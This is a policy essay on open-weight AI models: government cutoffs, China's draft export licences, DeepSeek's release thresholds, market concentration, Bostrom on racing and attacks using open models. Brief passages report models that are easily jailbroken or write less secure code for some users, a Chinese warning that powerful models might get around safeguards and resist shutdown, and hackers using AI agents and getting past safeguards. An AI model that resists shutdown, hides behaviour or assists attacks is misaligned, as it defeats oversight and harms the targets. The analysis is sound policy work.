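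Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a government use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open model at home, and regularly practise switching between them. In a June memorandum, President Trump similarly told American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

This would leave a country with weaker models during a cutoff, but much of network defense, such as reading logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model. For a poor country, even the backup may be a lower priority than ordinary security. Most AI-assisted attacks so far have used old weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software, and fixing these costs much less than training a model.

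### Open models as American influence

Each country that prepares for a cutoff reduces what the United States can gain from controlling closed models. Many Americans would prefer influence that doesn't frighten customers away.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* called for a supportive environment for open models, which the administration thought could become global standards in business and research, but left the decision to publish to developers. The following month, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, praised the plan for promoting exports of American AI and hardware instead of retreating. In June 2026, the same administration issued a directive that cut off all foreigners' access to Fable 5.

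Supporters of releasing American weights hope that foreigners who build on them will learn American tools, hire people who know those tools, and buy American chips and cloud services. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* compares this with the spread of American operating systems and software. It argues that if Washington blocks ordinary foreign customers, they will buy AI from somebody else.

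China has so far done better at this. The Tony Blair Institute reported in February 2026 that Chinese models made up about 50 to 60 percent of new open-model adoption and American models 25 to 30 percent. Lambert had started the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025 to reverse the trend. The project argues that the United States needs laboratories devoted to open models, with at least 10,000 advanced chips to train them.

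The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to get regular releases of open models from companies that already have the chips. Developers have asked Congress for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, the institute would have them publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent safety tests. It thinks American open models lose users partly because their release dates are unpredictable. The institute admits the plan would be difficult, because each model would have to be good enough to beat a Chinese rival and safe enough to publish, without threatening existing firms' intellectual property.

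It is unclear how much influence a country gains when others use its models. Download counts are evidence that people use a model, but not that a government changes its policy because of it. Japan helped pay for models built on DeepSeek and Qwen and is still an American ally. Ukraine would probably listen to Washington whether or not it used Gemma, because it relies on American support in much more important ways. Open models seem more likely to help a country win business and shape technical standards than win diplomatic arguments.

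### Whether to restrict Chinese models

Some officials think the United States should also drive Chinese models out of its own market. They have at least three complaints, and each would justify a different policy.

The most direct concern about Chinese models is security. The Manhattan Institute says that independent tests found them far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and that several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. That is a good reason to keep them away from weapons and power stations, but it matters less for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday bookings.

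China hawks also fear that American companies will come to depend on cheap Chinese models. According to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks through Kimi. If Beijing stopped companies from releasing new models, Airbnb and DoorDash would have to find replacements, but the copies they already have would still work.

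The third complaint is theft. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused China of taking American developers' work on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that distilled American models unlawfully. Sanctions would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

By July the White House was leaning towards banning particular Chinese models instead of all of them, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Decoder. Thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded on 24 July with a public letter against premature restrictions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarises their argument in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories accepted that nobody can recall published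 weights or easily trace altered copies, but said that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to a Microsoft count reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Most of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them out. OpenAI signed after the letter first appeared, although the *Times* reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price. Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, a position that still allows for restricting the dangerous ones.

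In a letter to officials on 22 July, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, said that a service run from China deserves stricter rules than Chinese model weights running on American computers, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The service can send customers' data to China, and its owner can turn it off. The weights alone allow neither, though they could still contain hidden behaviour or write bad code.

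Washington has mostly avoided the harshest options. It barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products and excluded the company from government contracts. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By 18 November officials were considering whether to require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

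Requiring companies to disclose which models they use would cost less than a ban and would let customers decide. But a notice that only named the model wouldn't distinguish Airbnb's booking assistant from a Chinese model that writes software for a bank. Officials would learn more if companies also had to say where the model runs and what it can access.

Restrictions would be riskier if Washington tried to extend them to its allies. A country that gave up Chinese open models at America's request would lose its main protection against an American cutoff. It would probably agree only if it had a comparable replacement. A strong American open model would be the replacement least exposed to another order from Washington, because the country could download and keep it.

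## China's open releases and its proposed export licences

Many of the open models that could protect a country from an American cutoff come from China. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open source. Three months later his government proposed export licences for China's most advanced AI. By then some Chinese companies were becoming more careful about what they published.

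### Why open weights suited companies short of chips

A company with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers with the current one. Suppose a Chinese developer has 50,000 chips and would need 30,000 to serve customers in China and another 15,000 to serve foreign customers. If it serves everyone itself, it has 5,000 chips left for training. If it publishes the weights and foreign customers run the model on other people's machines, it has 20,000 left.

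A Chinese developer that releases its model openly gives up foreign revenue, but American export controls limit what it can buy with that revenue, so extra sales are worth less to it than to OpenAI. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that start-ups also needed investors and engineers, and that DeepSeek's success showed how much attention an open release could bring.

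Outsiders improve an open model at their own expense. They adapt it to new uses, and researchers look for faults that the developer missed. Both the developer and its rivals can use whatever these outsiders publish.

Cheap open models also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. A Chinese company gains from that only if it wins some of their customers, but the Chinese state may gain regardless, because American developers would have less money for their next models. Webster suggests that leaders in Beijing who want to respond to American chip controls may welcome this pressure on American companies. He also thinks foreigners who build on Chinese models might view China more favourably or buy its cloud services.

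None of this proves that the state planned the releases. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing, so officials evidently considered the risk acceptable. That is evidence that the state allowed the releases, and the companies had enough reasons of their own to publish. A national AI plan used the official phrase "open source and openness" in 2017, before today's language models existed, so Xi's use of it in July was not a new commitment to publishing weights.

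### Open abroad, controlled at home

Webster doubts that dissidents' potential use of the models would be the Communist Party's reason for stopping open releases, although some observers expect it to be. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. The most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Chinese regulations also require AI services inside the country to censor political content, and developers train some of that censorship into the weights before publishing them.

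A programmer in Berlin can retrain a Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen Square, but this doesn't change the answers chatbot users in Shanghai get. The Chinese Communist Party can therefore allow open weights abroad without giving up much control at home.

Beijing has been much stricter with companies that try to leave. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, recounts the case of Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. In August, Manus said it was independent again.

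Downloading a model gives a foreign company only that version. Buying Manus would have given Meta the engineers, the unpublished technology and control over later versions. A government can therefore allow the download and block the purchase without contradicting itself.

### From the summer meetings to the October draft

Chinese officials were considering limits on open models before Xi praised openness. In May a group of legal experts proposed simple registration for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary of the proposal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

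Reuters' sources said the commerce ministry had then met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreigners' access to the most advanced models, closed and open. Officials also talked about making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups. The sources did not know whether the limits on access would ever take effect. If they did, they might apply only to future models.

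Two of the sources said officials also worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might make "the same calculation as the US" once its own models became as dangerous.

In his speech on 17 July, Xi made four points, the first of which was about openness. The second was about risk awareness and keeping AI "secure and controllable", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. In September a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

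On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed in a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, meaning exporters would need a licence for them.

### How the tests for a restricted model combine

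The draft has four tests that could make a language model a restricted technology, and news reports disagreed about how the tests combine. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, described a restricted model as one trained on "important data" that also has at least two trillion parameters (essentially the same thing as weights) or ranks among the world's top ten. On that reading, a very large model trained only on public web pages would not be restricted.

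Chinese accounts that follow the annex more closely contradict this. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that training on important data is one entry in the list and that a model's core technology is another. The core technology entry has three alternative thresholds, and Rong also writes that meeting any one of them is enough. A model is therefore restricted if

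important data, **or** training compute ≥ 10²⁶ operations, **or** parameters ≥ 2 × 10¹², **or** a world top-ten ranking

Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model is exempt from this test if the data is lawfully public. It can also be exempt if such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total, provided that the developer takes the necessary precautions, the model doesn't repeat the data in its answers, and the data doesn't substantially improve core research in its field. In either case, the other three tests still apply. Exporting a model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be prohibited.

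The compute and size tests catch different models. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the compute threshold, but it is still restricted because of its size. A smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token could exceed the compute threshold before it reaches the size threshold.

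Whether a model meets the ranking test depends on its competitors. A model ranked tenth in the world today will leave the top ten when somebody releases a better one, even though its capabilities have not changed.

Rong writes that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and a version of Qwen3.8-Max are already public, so the draft would have little effect on them. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would not qualify for the same exemption.

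### APIs, foreign servers and downloads

Whether a developer needs a licence also depends on how it reaches foreign users. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the commerce ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the export rules |
| Model running on the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
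| Unpublished model running on somebody else's computers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| New open-source release | An export that qualifies for an automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the export rules |

The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the US government's June directive, which treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's API as an export. Under the draft, a French company could keep sending questions to a restricted model in Shanghai without anyone needing a licence. Amazon could run Kimi K3 because anyone can download it, but Alibaba would need a licence to give Amazon the unpublished weights of a restricted Qwen model.

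The ministry said automatic licences would let exports go ahead almost as soon as companies reported them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Even if officials approve every release, filing would give them advance notice and an easy point to intervene. Selling access through an API would also require less paperwork than publishing the weights.

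One part of the system took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before selling any of the listed technologies abroad, licensing them for use abroad or transferring control of the company that owns them to foreigners. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The rule also covers transactions that were already under way.

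The first releases went through quickly. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, said on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing. The broadcaster had an interest in reassuring customers, but the two companies it named could have contradicted it.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to rely on its proposed exemptions before the final version. The registration requirement continues until that version takes effect.

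### What the companies changed

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen without weights. But on 4 December the news site TechNode listed the release of an open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Its name indicates 35 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the draft's threshold.

Separating its models in this way would have made commercial sense for Alibaba even without pressure from Beijing. The company owns a large cloud business, so it can earn money by running its best model for customers while the smaller ones attract developers. Meta had made a similar split in October.

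Tencent and Moonshot kept publishing their models but made them less capable. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from Hy4 before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers can do this by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Teaching the model a skill it never learned requires suitable data and takes more work than removing a safeguard. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

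In October the security company CrowdStrike had already said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do harm.

Ding and Anderson connect the changes to the October draft, which would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. But Z.ai had started earlier, reviewing GLM-5.3's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the model in August. That gave defenders a head start without keeping the model closed permanently.

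### When DeepSeek would withhold weights

DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company committed to continuing open releases but explained when it would withhold weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a strong score in mathematics doesn't affect its grade for cyberattacks.

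If a new model scores m in one area, the strongest existing open model scores o, and the frontier reference is f, the levels work roughly like this:

| Level | Score | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | m < o | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | o ≤ m < f | Analysis of whether the model could cross a safety "red line", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
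| L3 | m ≥ f | The same steps, and documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red lines |

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it tests the model without the filters that protect its own website and API, because people who download the weights won't have those filters. For L2 models, it also considers releasing the weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The committee has at least seven members from teams such as safety, law, policy and product, and may invite outside experts.

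The grades are relative, so a model's grade can fall even though the model is no less dangerous. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 for hacking and the frontier reference is 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2. If another company then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model becomes L1. This is partly reasonable, because a model adds less danger once criminals can download a better one. But if several developers follow the same rule, each release makes the next one easier to approve.

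The red lines are meant to set a fixed limit. They come from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网. They depend on where people will run the model, who might misuse it and how much it would help them do so. DeepSeek acknowledged that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement.

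DeepSeek has also begun to use outside testers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company commissioned Concordia to assess an August version of V4 Pro, and that Concordia published the result on 25 November. This is a useful step because, according to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

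But DeepSeek would record the safety margin for an L3 release internally, so outsiders would have to trust its judgement. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Users had saved copies, but no explanation appeared on the site, so it is unclear whether the published version still applies.

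### Safety, a narrowing gap or bargaining power

If safety were Beijing's main reason for the draft, officials would restrict dangerous abilities no matter who was ahead. The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits this explanation, and so does the licence requirement for tools that find software flaws. But a restricted model's open release would get an automatic licence, while a private deal with one foreign cloud company would need ordinary approval. If officials were mainly afraid of misuse, they would probably have applied the stricter rule to open releases.

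A government that wanted to protect a narrowing gap would guard its most advanced technology and allow exports of older technology. The top-ten test does this, and the ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they became outdated, in answers that ITHome reprinted. The draft also covers solar manufacturing, where China leads, and unpublished training methods as well as finished models. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly saw its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets because they were catching up with American ones. The automatic licences also count against this explanation, because rivals can study any model a Chinese company publishes.

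If Beijing wanted export licences for bargaining, it would want a broad power that it rarely had to use. It would keep foreign customers supplied while reminding them that it could refuse the next release. Thorbecke reads the draft this way in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. China set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. That gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the algorithm.

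The draft also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. This gives countries a reason to join. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News, presented the draft as retaliation for American chip controls, though the ministry said it did not target any country. No report has described Beijing demanding something in exchange for a licence, so the bargaining explanation still mostly describes what officials could do.

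Together, bargaining power and the protection of unpublished technology are a better explanation than safety for how the draft treats companies and cloud deals. Safety better explains what Tencent and Moonshot did. They made their models less capable of attacks but still gave away the weights, which a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would have kept.

Safety would be a more plausible reason for the draft if officials began refusing licences for dangerous open releases. If they refused licences only to companies from countries that restricted chip sales to China, bargaining would be the more likely reason.

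### Does openness depend on being behind?

China's record partly supports the idea that a state favours openness while its companies are behind and grows more cautious as they catch up. Chinese developers gained a great deal from open weights when few foreigners knew their models, but by late 2026 they had customers and something worth protecting. DeepSeek's policy ties openness directly to competitive position, since its strictest conditions apply only to a model that has reached the frontier in some dangerous skill.

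But Chinese models also became more dangerous as they caught up, and the companies could earn more from selling access. Any of these changes could have made the companies more cautious. Meta closed its flagship model while it was behind its American rivals, so companies don't always keep their models open until they catch up.

China's best models were still months behind American ones on most tests, and its companies were still short of chips, so the original reasons for publishing had not disappeared. This may be why Beijing proposed a licensing system that would approve most open releases almost automatically. DeepSeek has trailed the American leaders at hacking by months, so a model with a similar lag would not reach L3 in that area. The company has not yet had to decide whether to openly release a model that matches the best American ones at hacking.

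## Whether open weights spread power

When DeepSeek publishes a model, it gives up control over every copy that others download. Supporters of open weights hope that enough such releases will keep any one company or government from controlling AI. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group could have powers that everyone else lacked (quoted in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017).

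The strongest argument that open weights spread power is that they let outsiders sell a competing service, inspect the model for faults, adapt it to needs its developer ignores, and keep running it after the developer or its government wants them to stop. A customer who can leave with a copy doesn't have to rely on the developer's promises. But each of these also takes chips, data or skilled people, which publishing a model doesn't supply.

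### What it takes to use the weights

Adapting a small model is cheap. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Larger organisations adapt larger models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the accounting firm EY is tuning Nvidia's open models to handle financial documents. EY needs its own documents and some engineers to do this, but not a frontier training run.

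Running a leading model independently is much harder. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses only 8 to 16 billion of them at a time, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the computer still has to store all 552 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A hospital would probably rent a large open model from a cloud company, which could cut off its access. The hospital would still be better off than with a closed model, because it could move the same model to another host.

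Researchers can't inspect a model properly without knowing what it learned from. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Anyone can test whether one of these models avoids a political subject, but it is much harder to find a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

Competition is easiest for companies that only want to serve a model. A company with enough chips can start selling access to Kimi K3 soon after downloading it. To build a better model than K3, it would need many more chips and people who know how to train one.

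### Who makes open models, and who uses them

Longpre and colleagues assembled the fullest record of the open-model market from Hugging Face's download logs for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. Some software automatically downloads old models without using them, so for most comparisons they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Annotators also recorded details such as size and training method for 2,875 of the most popular models.

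Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Then Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and thousands of people published their own adaptations. Companies' share of all downloads fell from about 70 percent in the early years to 37 percent in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 percent.

This is good evidence that open weights let more people take part, though someone who adapts Stable Diffusion to imitate watercolours hasn't trained a competing model. The researchers credited downloads of adapted models in two ways, first to the person who adapted the model and then to the developer of the original, and thought both methods were valid.

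Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14 percent of downloads, and Chinese developers passed American ones, with 17.1 percent to 15.8 percent. About another 22 percent went to three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. These groups have some power too, since a model they don't repackage is harder for most people to use.

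The typical model that people downloaded in 2025 was far from the frontier. The median had 406 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 7,000 times as large. The average was much higher than the median, at 20.8 billion, because a few users were running very large models.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a student may download one and never use it. Records of paid requests avoid this problem but cover fewer users. On a service run by the software company Vercel, open models rose from 13 percent of tokens in April 2026 to 56 percent in August but accounted for only 14 percent of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

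### How competition among hosts lowers prices

The developer of a closed model has to recover its training costs from customers. A company that hosts somebody else's open model has no training costs, so its main expense is computing:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a machine / millions of tokens served per hour

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine costs a host $20 an hour and serves 40 million tokens in that time, or 50 cents per million. If the host charges $2 per million, another can charge $1 and still make a good profit, and hosts will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 50 cents. A small host whose machines are busy only half the time spends $1 per million and can't survive at that price. Competition therefore helps customers, but it favours large cloud companies that get chips cheaply and keep them busy.

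The table compares list prices from September 2026, as reported by Outlook Business. The last column shows the cost of a job with 10 million input tokens and one million output tokens.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $4 | $20 | $60 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $30 |
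| Qwen3-Coder-Next, short requests | Open | $0.30 | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | $0.15 to $0.30 | $0.60 to $1.20 | $2.10 to $4.20 |

These are the developers' own prices, and competing hosts may charge less for the open models. The job's cost is calculated as if every model needed the same number of tokens, which is rarely true.

Open models aren't always cheaper. The open model Kimi K3 costs 25 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol but 50 percent more than Claude Sonnet 5. When ability is similar, the saving is fairly modest. Mozilla found on 1 September that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index. Much larger savings come from weaker models like V4.1 Flash.

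Closed developers have since become more competitive. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an analysis by the software company Village, identifies the strongest model at each price, using the estimated cost of a whole task instead of the price per token. In June, an open model was the best choice at 41 percent of the budgets considered. By the end of October, that share had fallen to 3 percent.

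Competition from open models may be part of the reason closed ones became better value, though Village's figures can't establish this. If it is, people who use only closed models also benefit from open ones. But closed developers might raise their prices again if others stopped releasing open models.

Low hosting prices make it hard for an open model's developer to pay for the next training run, and hosts that undercut the developer also take away its revenue. Bostrom points out that an inventor can give an idea away and still profit by owning something that the idea makes more valuable. Nvidia can do this with its open models because people who run them usually need chips, which Nvidia sells. Low hosting prices therefore favour developers that can make money from chips or cloud services, or that have patient investors.

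### Power that the developer keeps

A developer that publishes its weights still chooses which model to release, when, and with what information, and it can stop releasing them. When Meta closed its best models, the people who had built on its earlier releases had no say. As Bostrom notes, a policy of openness that a developer can reverse isn't a credible promise to share more advanced AI later.

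Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, call this agenda-setting power and divide it into three kinds. The first is the power to define "open", which matters when a law treats open models more leniently. The second is control of infrastructure, which includes computing power and programmers' tools. The owner of a popular tool such as PyTorch can influence which designs other people try first. The third is the power to build values into a model. One example is the political censorship in DeepSeek's models, which most users will never remove by retraining.

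Smith and colleagues draw these categories from earlier research and don't measure how much power each developer has. They also held a workshop with people from universities, companies and public bodies, who disagreed about whether to aim for more openness or for access people could actually use. The difference matters because the Allen Institute for AI has already published powerful, fully open models, including their training data, but these get less attention and use than big companies' models.

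### Bostrom on openness and racing

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the first careful analysis of what openness would mean for very advanced AI. He considered two problems: how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can keep up with the leaders.

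That closeness makes the first problem harder. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. With a long lead it can wait, but if rivals are close behind, it has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and letting a less careful rival win. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower, because only a developer far ahead could accept a system that ran at a hundredth of the speed for a while.

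A larger number of rivals also makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of going ahead without adequate safeguards, then

chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 percent, the chance is 14 percent with three developers and 79 percent with thirty. Thirty developers would also find it much harder to agree to wait.

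Bostrom also thought openness had benefits for safety, because outside researchers can find dangers that a developer's own staff overlook. They may help more with safety than with performance, since it is easier to fool yourself about whether your system is safe than about whether it works. He thought openness would be mostly good in the near term. He was tentative about the long term, but leaned towards thinking that closer races would increase the risk of catastrophe.

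His conclusion depends on several assumptions. He defined openness as developers promptly publishing their code and scientific ideas, which would narrow the gap between rivals more than publishing weights does. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it and learn from its answers, but doesn't get everything Moonshot learned while training it.

He also assumed that closed development would leave the leader some room to slow down, but so far it has left little. The leading closed developers have overtaken each other so often that if one had paused for six months, its closed rivals would have passed it first, and open models would have caught up at about the end of the pause. Stopping open releases would therefore give the leaders little extra time unless they also agreed to wait together. Such an agreement would be easier to reach, though, with fewer developers close behind.

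Bostrom's prediction about who would gain power depends on what limits AI progress. If computing power is the main limit, sharing ideas helps governments and rich companies that can buy chips. If the last step is a single clever idea, sharing everything else gives a small group a better chance of finding it. Computing power seems to be the tighter limit at present, given training costs and chip shortages in 2026, so publishing weights is unlikely to help a small group overtake OpenAI.

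A person's view of risk also depends on whether they think attack will be easier than defence. Bostrom feared a technology that would make destruction easy to cause and hard to prevent. The more people who had such a technology, the more likely somebody would be to use it.

### Attackers get the same copy

Publishing a model also gives power to criminals and foreign spies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the case that drew the most attention. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine organisations. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model, in this case mostly DeepSeek, plan an attack and divide the work among several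 AI agents.

The attackers used familiar methods. At one Greek government body, they used authentication keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys. The AI mainly let the group try more targets. If the group got into one organisation in 22, it would have about one success from 20 targets and nine from 200. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike expects such tools to let small teams attack many targets at once.

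How much of this harm comes from open weights is a question of marginal risk, the test that NTIA applied in 2024:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose criminals using existing models and ordinary tools would do $100 million of damage next year, and that the damage would rise to $110 million if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk of publishing it is $10 million, even if criminals use the new model in every attack.

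By this standard, the 200 targets are weak evidence against open weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX's documentation suggests the framework can also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It isn't clear whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of DeepSeek's model or used DeepSeek's online service, which the company could have cut off. Price probably wasn't decisive either. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which at list prices would cost $210 to $420 with V4.1 Flash and $5,600 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a state could easily pay either amount.

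An earlier case is even less alarming. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that a Chinese hacker had DeepSeek search for targets and attack them with little supervision. All of the AI's attacks failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks discovered the operation because the AI had misconfigured a file server and exposed everything on it.

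But open weights do make some difference. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to write malicious software. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the groups like DeepSeek because they can customise it and its safeguards are weak. They also want American models, but have to work much harder to get around the safeguards. Some succeed, including a group that used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. Other things may have contributed to the doubling, so it doesn't measure marginal risk, but it suggests that easy access to a weaker model can matter more to attackers than difficult access to a better one.

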